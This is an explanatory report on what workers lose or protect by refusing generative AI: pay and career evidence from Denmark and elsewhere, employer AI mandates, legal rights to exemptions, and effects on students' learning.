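A trial's average describes the people who took part and used the tool. Suppose an accounting firm offers AI to a random 100 of its bookkeepers, 80 use it, and the group's output rises by 12 percent compared with bookkeepers who got no offer. If the offer made no difference to the 20 who ignored it, then:

gain from the offer = share who used the tool × average gain among those who used it
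12 percent = 0.8 × 15 percent

Economists call the 15 percent a local average treatment effect. It doesn't measure how the tool would have affected the other 20 bookkeepers. The firm's results would be the same whether they would have gained 30 percent from using it or lost 10. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer-service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, estimates the same kind of effect because some staff never used the tool they were given.

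Refusers would probably gain less than average from using AI. Some have judged correctly that it wouldn't help them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, participants who thought they could do a task faster themselves did it without AI. Many of them were probably right, since people tend to overrate AI on simple tasks. Refusers would also be beginners, and someone who resents a tool is unlikely to put much effort into learning it.

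Other evidence suggests that many people who refuse AI would gain as much from it as anyone. The Danish workers whom Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed often didn't use ChatGPT even when they expected it to save them time. Refusal also seems more common among Americans who never went to college, and less educated people gained the most in the Argentine trial.

The reason for refusing AI therefore matters when estimating what someone loses by it. A programmer who has tried AI on his own code and found it slow has some evidence that he loses little. The translator objects to what chatbots are doing to her trade, which is unrelated to whether one would speed up her work, so the best guess at her loss is the average gain for translators of similar skill. In Merali's translation trial, the gains were four times larger for lower-skilled translators, so if she is good at her job, she probably loses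 much less than a weaker colleague would.

A larger trial now under way will measure who takes up AI tools and what they gain from them. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) describes how a large technology firm gave the tools to a random selection of its sales and support staff over several quarters in 2024 and 2025. Bloom and Moore plan to compare the effects by skill and length of service, but they won't be able to observe what the tools would have done for staff who ignored them. Measuring that would require paying refusers to use AI, and those with the strongest objections would probably turn down the money.

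## Pay and career records of users and non-users

A worker who produces less without AI earns less only if her employer notices the difference and pays her less for it. The best evidence on whether employers do this comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers about AI to official earnings records. By December 2024, two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Danes who used chatbots at work had no measurable gain in pay over those who didn't.

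### How the Danish comparison works

In late 2024 Humlum and Vestergaard repeated their survey of 11 exposed occupations, asking about all chatbots, not just ChatGPT. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces completed it. Tax records supplied each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation from well before ChatGPT existed.

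Only about 22 percent of those invited took part, so the results could be skewed if people who like AI were more likely to respond. To check this, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the size of the prize for taking part. Bigger prizes attracted more people, but the share who used chatbots at work stayed nearly the same.

A user in this study is anyone who had ever used a chatbot for work. The comparison group is non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots. In simplified form, the difference-in-differences equation is:

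log of earnings in a month = the worker's own usual level + effects of occupation, age, sex and experience in that month + β × (uses a chatbot) + everything unmeasured

The worker's usual pay level accounts for any lasting difference in pay between users and non-users. The β for each month measures how much that pay gap had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

### Two years without a change in the pay gap

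Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users in the same occupation, and other users earned about 4 percent more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT, much as computer users in the 1980s and 1990s already earned more before they got computers. The gaps hardly changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The monthly estimates rule out a change of more than 3 percent, and the yearly averages, which also adjust for users' pay having risen slightly faster before ChatGPT, rule out a change of more than 2 percent.

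Hours, hourly wages and the chance of having a job did not change either. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on the earnings of daily users, people who had started by 2023, or people who saved more than an hour on each day they used a chatbot. There was no clear effect in any of the 11 occupations, although the estimates for individual occupations are much less precise. Rigid pay scales can't be the whole explanation, because there was no clear effect for software developers, most of whom negotiate pay with their own employer in Denmark, or for teachers, most of whom are paid under central agreements.

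In the survey, 97.7 percent of users and 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. The non-users' answers are useful because difference-in-differences measures changes in the pay gap between the two groups, so it can't detect a loss that hits everyone in an occupation equally. People would probably have noticed a large loss of this kind, but they could easily have missed a slightly smaller raise.

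Some non-users got extra work because of AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new tasks, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

### How little of the saved time reached pay

In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) calculated that users saved an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours. Rounded to 3 percent, that is 1.2 hours in a 40-hour week. This figure can be used to estimate how much pay a typical non-user missed.

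The survey also asked users how much chatbots had changed their earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard compared these answers with the time users said they saved and estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of the saving turned into pay, a share economists call the pass-through. At that rate, a worker who saved 72 minutes was paid for between two and five of them.

The table applies this to someone who earns $1,000 a week. It also includes an estimate from Swedish pay records, which Humlum and Vestergaard cite, that workers normally receive about 26 percent of a gain in their own productivity.

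| Share of the time saving that reaches pay | Extra pay per week | Extra pay as a share of earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (low Danish estimate) | $0.90 | 0.09% |
| 7% (high Danish estimate) | $2.10 | 0.21% |
| 26% (Swedish estimate) | $7.80 | 0.78% |
| 100% | $30.00 | 3% |

By the Danish estimates, a non-user at this level of pay misses out on roughly $50 to $110 a year. But the pay records can only rule out the last row of the table, because the 2025 version of the study excludes effects above 1 percent and the 2026 version excludes effects above 2 percent. If employers had rewarded AI gains as generously as Swedish employers reward other gains, the records would probably still have shown no effect. The study is therefore strong evidence that employers didn't pay workers in full for the time they saved. Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution about the 3 to 7 percent range because it depends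 on workers' own reports.

Employers may have had little reason to pay chatbot users more. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that a firm may be reluctant to reward people for using chatbots it hasn't endorsed. Workers may also accept the same pay if a chatbot makes their job easier or more pleasant.

### Users who changed occupation

The one difference between users and non-users was that, by December 2024, users were working more hours in their latest occupation, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. That is roughly the gap we would see if the share of people who had moved into a new occupation were four percentage points higher among users. The two groups had followed the same trend before ChatGPT. The effect was strongest in IT support and also appeared to some extent in office clerical work. In both, newcomers need no formal licence and have more freedom to choose their tools.

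The size of the effect depends on the method. When Humlum and Vestergaard subtracted users' earlier trend, the estimate for 2024 fell to about 1.3 percent of a full-time job, or 4.1 percent for daily users. If the real effect grew gradually, subtracting the trend also removes part of it.

Between November 2022 and December 2024, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched occupation than for other Danish workers. About 3 of the 12 points came from moving into better-paid occupations. The rest could have come from promotions, better employers or longer hours.

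The comparison group was everyone employed in Denmark in both months, most of whom had presumably stayed in the same occupation, so the result doesn't mean that non-users who changed occupation missed out on a 12-point raise. People often change occupation because the new job pays more, whether or not they use AI. Comparing users who switched with non-users who switched would be fairer, but the study does not report this. Changing occupation could also lead people to use AI, since someone who has just started in IT support has more questions for a chatbot than someone who has done it for ten years.

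Even if chatbots caused the whole 12 points, four extra switchers in every hundred users would raise users' average earnings by only about 0.5 percent (0.04 × 12), well below what the study could detect.

### What the records can't show about refusers

The Danish comparison group probably includes both refusers and passive non-users, and the study doesn't separate them. If a third of the group had refused AI, as in the American data, and only those people lost pay, an average loss of 2 percent among all non-users, the largest loss consistent with the records, would mean that refusers lost an average of 6 percent. Refusers could also be doing better than other non-users, for example if they were established experts with loyal clients.

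People who decline AI when their employer wants them to use it are most at risk of a penalty. The main comparison leaves them out, but in a separate check Humlum and Vestergaard found that non-users in workplaces that encouraged chatbots had fared about the same as non-users elsewhere. Encouragement is much milder than a mandate, though, and the study does not cover employers who dismiss or hold back staff for not using AI.

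The survey also missed people who had already left the 11 occupations, because Statistics Denmark drew the sample from people working in them in June 2024. A journalist who refused AI and lost her job in 2023, for example, would not be included. A separate analysis partly fills this gap by tracking everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left. Their hours changed no more where the employer encouraged chatbots than where it didn't.

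The study does not cover freelance translators, because translators are not among its 11 occupations and its pay records include only employees. Freelance translators' losses may have little to do with whether they use AI. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, demand for writing, translation and similar work on freelance platforms fell by 20 to 50 percent after ChatGPT arrived. Translators who adopted AI would have faced the same shrinking market.

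*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) suggests that employees can also lose pay this way. It compares neighbourhoods by how exposed their jobs were to generative AI in 2018. After 2022, wages in the more exposed neighbourhoods fell about 13 percent relative to the others. The estimate accounts for three other shocks from the same period, but it is wrong if wages in the two groups would have diverged without generative AI. The study measures exposure, not use, so it can't show whether people who used AI lost less than their neighbours.

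Selection also complicates comparisons between users and non-users. People who expected a promotion may have been more likely to try a chatbot, or less likely because they were too busy. Humlum and Vestergaard tried to avoid this problem by using only the differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, which individual workers don't choose. They still found no effect on pay.

### Job advertisements and CV experiments

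Job advertisements suggest a much larger reward for AI skills. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) cites an estimate that jobs requiring AI skills advertise about 20 percent higher pay than comparable jobs. This is not an estimate of what a worker loses by refusing to use ChatGPT, because "AI skills" can mean building AI systems as well as using them, and the firms that ask for them may pay everyone more. Advertisements also describe jobs, so they can't show what the same person would earn with and without the skill.

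Stephany and colleagues dealt with selection by using fictitious applicants. In August and September 2025 they showed pairs of CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, who had to choose which candidate to interview. The CVs were for office assistants, graphic designers and software engineers, and the researchers randomly varied whether a CV mentioned AI skills.

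AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being picked by 8 to 15 percentage points. Certificates added little beyond claiming the skill, except for office assistants without a degree, for whom a university certificate raised the chance by up to 25 points. AI skills also offset some or all of the disadvantage of being about 60 instead of 32. Older people use AI least, so many of them lack this advantage.

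The effect was weaker for graphic designers, whose recruiters worried more about AI's harm to creative work. It was also much weaker among recruiters who seldom used AI themselves. How much a designer loses by avoiding AI may therefore depend on the employer.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much AI skills matter in real hiring. Recruiters had to choose one candidate from each pair, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one, and they weren't going to work with the person they picked. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, funded the study. The CVs without AI skills simply didn't mention any, so the experiment can't show how recruiters would react to an applicant who openly refused to use AI.

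A test with real employers found much less benefit from AI qualifications. For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent 1,185 applications to British vacancies in a range of occupations and randomly added advanced AI qualifications, which the advertisements had not asked for, to some of them. Overall, the qualifications made no statistically significant difference to how often employers invited applicants to interview, but they helped in engineering and marketing.

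The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. If half the applications mentioned AI and about 15 percent of all applications led to an interview, chance could easily shift the difference between the two halves by four percentage points either way. Still, it is the better guide to ordinary vacancies, because the employers were deciding whom to interview. Employers who don't ask for AI skills don't seem to penalise applicants much for leaving them out. When an advertisement does require them, people who refuse to use AI may be unable to apply.

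### Fewer jobs for the youngest workers

The largest change in the records is among people starting their careers. In *Highlights from the new revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use data from ADP, which runs the payroll for one in six American workers. They see no widespread job losses linked to AI. But employment of young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI has fallen behind, and the gap was still widening in mid-2026.

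Meng and Chen (2026) put that employment gap at 19 percent for people aged 22 to 25 in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* Employment of older workers in the same occupations mostly held steady or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. The change was in employment rather than wages, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*, a summary on a payroll industry site. Comparing the pay of employed people would therefore miss it.

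Whether AI caused the decline is disputed. Chandar, one of the researchers, describes the results as "Correlations, not causal" in *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026). Meng and Chen point out that the gap shrinks after adjusting for education and that part of it predates generative AI. They also cite a separate estimate by Tucker, who finds a 12.4 percent decline among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Young workers in these jobs fell behind similarly around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which makes this kind of historical comparison, also presents its estimates as descriptive.

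Denmark had the same decline in several exposed occupations, including software development, law and marketing. Humlum and Vestergaard could check whether it was happening at firms that had taken up AI, and it wasn't. The share of 22- to 25-year-olds among staff changed no differently in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in the rest. The estimates leave room for a fall of at most a third of a percentage point at those workplaces, which made up 43 percent of the total:

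Largest possible contribution of these workplaces: 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points
Total fall in the young workers' share: about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 percent

Firms that encouraged AI can therefore explain less than a quarter of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy may have caused the rest, or that firms may have frozen hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

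In contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. They counted a firm as an adopter if its job advertisements asked for generative AI skills, while the Danish survey asked employees about their workplace. Both findings could be right, because firms that advertise for AI specialists may be investing far more in AI than firms that only encourage staff to use a chatbot.

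For a graduate who can't find a first job, using AI may make little difference. If firms hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work, users and non-users compete for the same smaller number of jobs. Refusing to use AI would put her at a further disadvantage only if employers favoured applicants with AI skills.

The absence of wider job losses is not very reassuring either. AI had saved only about 2 percent of working hours, so even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved, the fall in employment would be hard to detect. Meng and Chen calculated the size of that fall and found that two sets of American data that appear to show no effect could not rule it out.

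### What would reveal a later penalty

A penalty for not using AI could easily take longer than two years to appear. Most Danish workers in the study negotiate their pay once a year, and employers seldom cut salaries. Someone who refuses AI would probably notice a smaller raise first, then a missed promotion or a lower starting salary in her next job. American jobseekers who searched online found work no faster in 1998–2000 but much faster by 2005–2008. AI agents also spread mainly after the Danish records end.

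The cheapest next step would be to add the 2025 and 2026 tax records of the people who answered the 2024 survey, which would show whether that year's non-users have since fallen behind. But many of them will have started using AI in the meantime, which would hide a penalty for those who held out. Researchers would need to ask the same people every year whether and how much they use AI, and whether they have decided against it. They would also have to follow people who become self-employed or lose their jobs, and record how long the unemployed take to find work and what it pays.

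A survey that singles out refusers also needs enough of them. Ignoring some complications, the smallest pay gap that a study has a good chance of detecting is:

smallest gap = 2.8 × 0.29 × √(1/refusers + 1/users)

The 2024 survey of Danish workers had about 10,000 non-users and 14,800 users. If a third of the non-users were refusers, it could have detected an earnings gap of about 1.6 percent between refusers and users. This estimate uses a standard deviation of 0.29 for two-year earnings changes among similar workers, and a multiplier of 2.8 on the standard error, which gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real gap. If a later survey of the same size found only 5,000 non-users and the same proportion had refused, the smallest detectable gap would be about 2.1 percent. It would be larger still over four years, because pay varies more over four years than over two. As AI use spreads, a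 penalty for refusing it becomes harder to detect unless researchers deliberately recruit more refusers.

ADP's American payroll data run to mid-2026, but the studies based on them compare occupations by exposure to AI. To compare users with non-users, they would need data on which employees use it. *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, a job-application experiment by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere, was scheduled to run from February to August 2026. It uses fictitious applications and tracks employers' responses over several months, so it could show whether employers have started to care more about AI skills since Firpo and colleagues sent out their applications.

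## Employers that require AI, and rights to refuse

The Danish pay records cover employers that, at most, encouraged staff to use chatbots. Since 2025 some large companies have required it, and staff who refuse can miss a promotion or lose their jobs.

### How mandates work

Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 800,000 staff, has one of the best-documented mandates. In February 2026 it began recording some senior employees' weekly logins to its AI tools. It told associate directors and senior managers by email that they would need "regular adoption" of AI to reach leadership positions, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report. Accenture confirmed the email to CNBC, according to HRD's *Accenture ties AI use to leadership promotions*.

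Log-ins are easy to count but are a poor measure of anyone's work. If Accenture checks only log-ins, a manager can meet the condition by opening the tools every Monday and then ignoring them, while one who does excellent work without them fails it. Two people familiar with the policy called some of the tools "broken slop generators".

Other companies measure AI use differently. *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026) describes the rules at KPMG, Meta and Ring, Amazon's home-security company. *Google, Meta, Amazon* (Barth, 2026) covers Google, and *Adopt or Else* (Jordamøn, 2026) covers the payments company Block.

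| Company | What it looks at | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Weekly log-ins by some senior staff | Promotion to leadership |
| KPMG | How staff meet the firm's AI goals | Annual review, from 2026 |
| Google | Software engineers' use of AI | Performance review, from 2026 |
| Meta | "AI-driven impact", with a count of code written with AI | Performance review, from 2026 |
| Ring | Applicants' own account of how they use AI | Promotion |
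| Block | Daily use of generative AI | Performance review |

Some of these accounts come from the companies and others from leaks. KPMG's global AI workforce lead, Niale Cleobury, described its rule to Bloomberg, and Ring's founder said publicly that Ring's rule was meant to reward "innovative thinking". Business Insider reported Meta's rule from an internal memo, and the account of Google's rule comes from a Wall Street Journal article that Barth summarises.

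An employer can also reward AI use, so that refusers miss out on a raise without being marked down. The marketing software company Omnisend planned raises of 2 to 4 percent for staff it considered outstanding AI users, judging them partly on the time and money they saved. Even a 2 percent raise is nearly ten times the highest Danish estimate of chatbot users' pay gains (0.21 percent). Employees who used AI but weren't considered outstanding would also miss the raise.

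According to Barth, some companies test applicants for AI skills and reject those who can't show any. This penalty is hard to see from outside because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down.

The clearest case of dismissal comes from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding assistants, then called a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't. Some had a good reason, such as having just come back from a trip, and he fired the rest. He didn't say how many he fired, or whether they objected to AI or had just ignored an instruction.

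Accenture's "exits" are a weaker example, though people often cite them. In September 2025 its chief executive, Julie Sweet, said the firm was parting with people for whom retraining was "not a viable path", according to The Irish Times' *Accenture to ‘exit’ staff who cannot be retrained for age of AI* (2025). The workforce had shrunk by more than 11,000 in three months. But Sweet was referring to people who couldn't learn the skills the firm wanted, and demand for consulting was also weak, so the 11,000 can't be counted as refusers.

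### Duolingo's reversal

On 28 April 2025 Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that it would become "AI-first". The company would consider AI use in hiring and performance reviews, and would stop giving contractors work that AI could do. Many users wrote that they were deleting the app, and von Ahn told the Financial Times that he had not expected the reaction. In May he said that he did not see AI replacing Duolingo's employees.

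Some staff asked whether the company just wanted them to use AI for its own sake. In April 2026 von Ahn said on the *Silicon Valley Girl* podcast that Duolingo had dropped AI use from its reviews (Munis, 2026, *‘I’m not going to force you’*). He said the most important thing was to do the job as well as possible, and that AI often helped but he would not force it on people when it didn't. He said the old rule had pushed something that "in some cases did not fit".

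He also said that AI-written code could be hard to debug and that AI was not consistently reliable at writing stories for the app. In a statement to *Fortune*, the company said only that it refined its approach as it learned what worked.

After Duolingo's change, an engineer there who refuses AI and writes code by hand should get the same review as colleagues who produce as much, but her manager can still mark her down if she produces less. Von Ahn's remarks were about reviews, and Munis doesn't report whether AI use still counts in hiring.

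### How many employers dismiss refusers

Jordamøn reports on a 2025 survey of 1,295 American business leaders by AIResumeBuilder.com, a website for writing CVs with AI. In the survey, 58 percent said their companies required staff to use AI, and 10 percent of those companies fired employees who refused. That would be about 6 percent of all the companies, or some 75 respondents.

These percentages can't describe American companies in general. The representative survey cited by Brookings found that only about 9 percent of firms used AI at all, so 58 percent could hardly have required it. Jordamøn doesn't explain how the website found its respondents. Respondents may also have been describing what their company would do to an employee who refused to use AI, even if none ever had.

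There is no reliable count of workers who have lost their jobs for refusing AI. The US government's monthly job turnover survey counts dismissals but does not record whether refusing AI was the reason, and an employer who fires someone for refusing may cite poor performance or include the person in a larger round of layoffs.

In a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association, 37 percent of workers worried about falling behind colleagues if they didn't use AI (cited in Osmonbekov, 2026, *As bosses push workers to use AI*).

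### The arguments for and against requiring AI

Employers argue that people have to use AI to get good at it, and that many won't start unless someone makes them. According to a Deloitte survey of more than 3,200 business and IT leaders, cited by Barth, fewer than 60 percent of employees with access to AI used it in their daily work. The Danish experiment supports the employers' argument, because showing workers how much time ChatGPT could save them did not lead them to use it more. The St. Louis Fed's finding that people who have used AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks also supports it.

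Neither result shows that a mandate works better than training, the thing Danish workers most often said they lacked. Jordamøn cites ManpowerGroup's interviews with nearly 14,000 workers in 19 countries, which found that regular AI use rose 13 percent in 2025 while confidence in using the technology fell 18 percent. More than half of the workers had received no recent training of any kind. A company could test whether mandates work better by requiring AI in some teams, offering only training in others and comparing their work a year later.

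Companies also want a return on what they have spent. In a PwC survey that Jordamøn cites, 56 percent of companies reported gaining nothing from AI. Executives tend to blame staff who don't use the tools, but more use also costs more. Some Accenture employees were spending up to $1,000 a month on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. From 1 October 2026 the firm paid for only $29 a month per employee and told staff to charge anything above that to a project budget, according to Stan (2026) in *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month*. The cap need not keep staff from meeting the promotion rule, since a log-in costs very little.

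Accenture's results don't show whether the mandate helped the business. In October, Sweet told investors that AI was beginning to improve the firm's own profits (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*), and quarterly revenue was 6 percent higher than a year earlier. The promotion rule covers only some senior staff, so it can't explain much of either gain.

The third argument is consistency. Cleobury told Bloomberg that everyone at KPMG, down to the juniors, had a responsibility to bring AI to their work. If a team plans its deadlines around AI, one person working by hand can delay everyone. But AI can slow colleagues down too. According to Jordamøn's account of their *Harvard Business Review* article, researchers who spent eight months at a 200-person technology company found that software engineers had to review code that colleagues had written with AI, on top of full workloads.

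Workers who object to using AI often do so because they worry about quality. In a 2023 study, Boston Consulting Group consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a task outside the model's ability. This evidence counts most strongly against rules that require AI on every task, since a rule requiring only regular use would have let the consultants do that task without it. Newer tools can also do much more than GPT-4 could then.

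In Gallup's February 2026 poll, about a quarter of the non-users whose employers offered AI had tried it at work and not found it helpful (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026, *‘I don’t need help’*).

Liability matters most in jobs where someone has to sign the work. Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer in Louisiana, told O'Brien and Sanders that AI made up information when she used it for legal research, even with tools built for lawyers. She worried that judges would sanction colleagues for citing cases that don't exist. A firm can reasonably reply that lawyers should check AI's output, but checking takes time, and the lawyer is the one who faces the judge if she misses an error.

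Productivity figures don't address the objection that AI mandates limit workers' autonomy. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own presentations, because it took her time to learn how. A mandate would affect her if it assessed how much of her work involved AI, but not if it only counted log-ins.

### Religious exemptions in the United States

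In most American states an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and refusing to use software is generally not a protected reason. The main exception for an individual is religion. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate sincerely held religious beliefs unless doing so would cause "undue hardship". In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer claiming hardship must show substantial costs to its business, not just inconvenience.

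David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, used this law to avoid AI. He has been a Humanist for about 30 years, and Title VII can also cover beliefs that don't involve a god. He argued that using AI would violate his duty to take personal responsibility for the morality of his actions. He wrote to the university in late August 2026 and met with its equal opportunity office in September. The university granted his request on 25 September. The American Humanist Association, which helped him, says he still does all his job duties.

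The university gave up very little, because it had never required Durman to use AI. He applied in case it did so later, according to *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026). Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, got an exemption in May from what Corporate Compliance Insights describes as a large tech-entertainment company. Her case is more informative, because AI helps programmers more than it helps most people.

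Both employers agreed to the requests, so neither case sets a legal precedent (Nugent, 2026, *The right to not use AI at work*). If an employer refused, a court would have to decide how much lost output counts as a substantial cost. Microsoft's engineers merged 24 percent more code changes with the newest tools, so an engineer without them would merge about 19 percent fewer (1 − 1/1.24). One person's shortfall might matter to a company with 20 engineers but would hardly matter to one with 10,000.

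Employers will find hardship harder to prove if they already exempt other workers. The National Law Review describes an evangelical Christian who refused to use his employer's hand scanner because he thought it would give him the "Mark of the Beast". The employer let workers with hand injuries use a keypad but wouldn't let him, and an appeal court upheld a verdict of nearly $600,000 in his favour. By the same reasoning, Accenture might struggle to argue that it can't exempt one objector from a promotion rule that already exempts staff in 12 countries.

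The law gives much less help to people with other objections. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission distinguishes religious beliefs from personal preferences and from political or economic views, so a claim by the translator who objects to what chatbots are doing to her trade would probably fail. If she is freelance, Title VII doesn't cover her. Some strongly held ethical beliefs do qualify, but the boundary is unclear. Durman, for example, cited jobs and the environment alongside his Humanism.

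Employers should normally assume that a religious belief is sincere, according to the law firm Seyfarth, but they can investigate if there is evidence against it. Seyfarth's example is an employee who first complains that AI takes too long to learn and mentions religion only after hearing that using AI is compulsory.

A narrow request is easier to grant than a refusal of all AI. FordHarrison, another law firm, suggests that employers could let the worker do tasks by hand, pass a few AI tasks to colleagues or narrow the worker's role. But a narrower role could hold back the worker's career. Some requests may be impossible to grant. Epstein Becker Green, also a law firm, gives the example of an assembly line where AI has helped make every part, so even someone doing purely manual work handles parts made with AI's help.

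### Disability, age and the lawsuits of 2026

American law also requires employers to accommodate disabilities, which could help a worker whose condition makes an AI tool harmful or unusable. A New Jersey lawsuit involves a similar situation, though the worker objected to being monitored by AI rather than to working with it. Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, a remote worker for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions, alleges that the company fired her for refusing software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day. Her doctor had cited anxiety and flare-ups of lupus, according to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026).

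In a better-known but less relevant suit, Meta employees allege that the company used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026). No American court appears to have ruled on whether an employer may dismiss someone for refusing to use generative AI.

Older workers might have a claim even if they have no particular objection to AI. Employment lawyers warn that basing reviews on AI use risks "disparate impact", where a rule applied to everyone disadvantages a group the law protects. In Pew's poll, 42 percent of Americans aged 50 to 64 used chatbots, compared with 61 percent of those aged 30 to 49. If use at work followed the same pattern, and only AI users could be promoted, the older group would at first be about 70 percent as likely to qualify as the younger group. Such a claim would challenge the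 rule but would not establish an individual right to refuse AI.

### Unions and professional rules

Screenwriters have had some of the clearest contractual protection. The contract that the Writers Guild of America won after its 2023 strike barred studios from requiring writers to use AI software such as ChatGPT for writing work. Writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed, and studios had to tell writers if any material they gave them was AI-generated. The contract ran until 1 May 2026, so writers' rights now depend on the terms of its successor.

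The National Labor Relations Act gives American employees some protection even without a union. It covers workers who jointly discuss or object to their employer's use of AI, according to the law firm Stinson. But it excludes supervisors and managers, probably including many of the senior staff covered by Accenture's rule. It also generally doesn't protect people who stay at work but refuse part of the job.

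Professional rules can justify refusing particular uses of AI. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into AI tools that learn from what users type. A lawyer whose firm told her to enter such information without the client's consent would have good grounds to refuse. The same guidance suggested that lawyers might eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently, so professional rules could also come to require it.

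### Why Accenture exempted 12 European countries

Neither the Financial Times report nor Burleigh's article names the 12 countries or gives Accenture's reason for exempting them. The most likely explanation is that employees' representatives there have a legal say in how employers monitor staff.

Germany has particularly strong rules of this kind. In many German workplaces, employees elect a works council to represent them to management. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can record staff behaviour or performance, and German courts apply this rule to almost any AI system, according to the law firm Freshfields. Reaching agreement can take from a few weeks to several months.

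The Hamburg Labour Court ruled that a works council had no right to negotiate over staff use of ChatGPT because the employer received no data on who used it. The law firm Freshfields expects works councils to have a say when the employer can see that data. Accenture's rule depends on weekly log-ins by named individuals, so a German works council would almost certainly be entitled to negotiate over it.

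Works council rights may explain the European exemptions better than data protection law alone, because they vary much more between countries. The same basic data protection rules apply in all 27 EU countries, but Accenture exempted only 12 European ones. Works councils can't be why Accenture also exempted its US federal contracting division and some joint ventures.

German works councils also have a say over clear rules on how staff use AI, and employers must pay for an expert to advise the councils when necessary, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a "high-risk" system in the workplace, but it doesn't give the representatives a veto.

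German works councils give employees a collective say rather than an individual right to refuse. A council can agree to a mandate in return for training or limits on monitoring, and if the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board can decide. An employee who still refused would be breaking a valid rule, although she would be harder to dismiss under German law than in most American states.

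## What staying away protects

People who refuse AI give up some output and, at a company like Accenture, perhaps a promotion. In return they may keep their skills, reputation, privacy or job. The evidence is strongest for skills, because researchers have tested AI's effect on them in randomised trials.

### Students who practise with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of two chatbots with nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving solutions. The rest had no AI.

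Practice grades were 48 percent higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor. After the researchers took the chatbots away, the GPT Base group did 17 percent worse than students who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as them. A student who refused GPT Base would therefore have scored about 20 percent higher than one who used it (1 / 0.83 = 1.20), but refusing GPT Tutor would have made hardly any difference. Bastani and colleagues attribute the GPT Base group's lower scores to students using it as a "crutch" during practice.

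People may also give up sooner after using AI. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people did a reading comprehension task, about half of them with AI at first. Everyone did the last three problems without AI. The people who had used AI skipped more of these problems and solved 76 percent of them, compared with 89 percent for the others.

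Both trials tested people soon after they had used AI, so they can't show whether the loss lasts. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary school students in a county in central China for up to 30 months, using difference-in-differences to compare students who took up AI with students who never did. Adopters got 18 percent higher marks for homework and finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64. But within six months their scores on closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. After about two years, their scores on the high school and college entrance exams had fallen by 24 and 18 percent.

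Nearly all of the loss fell on the 81 percent of AI users who finished their homework faster than even the quickest non-users and still got high marks. These students had probably let AI do the work. Exam scores were similar for non-users and for AI users who spent as long on their homework.

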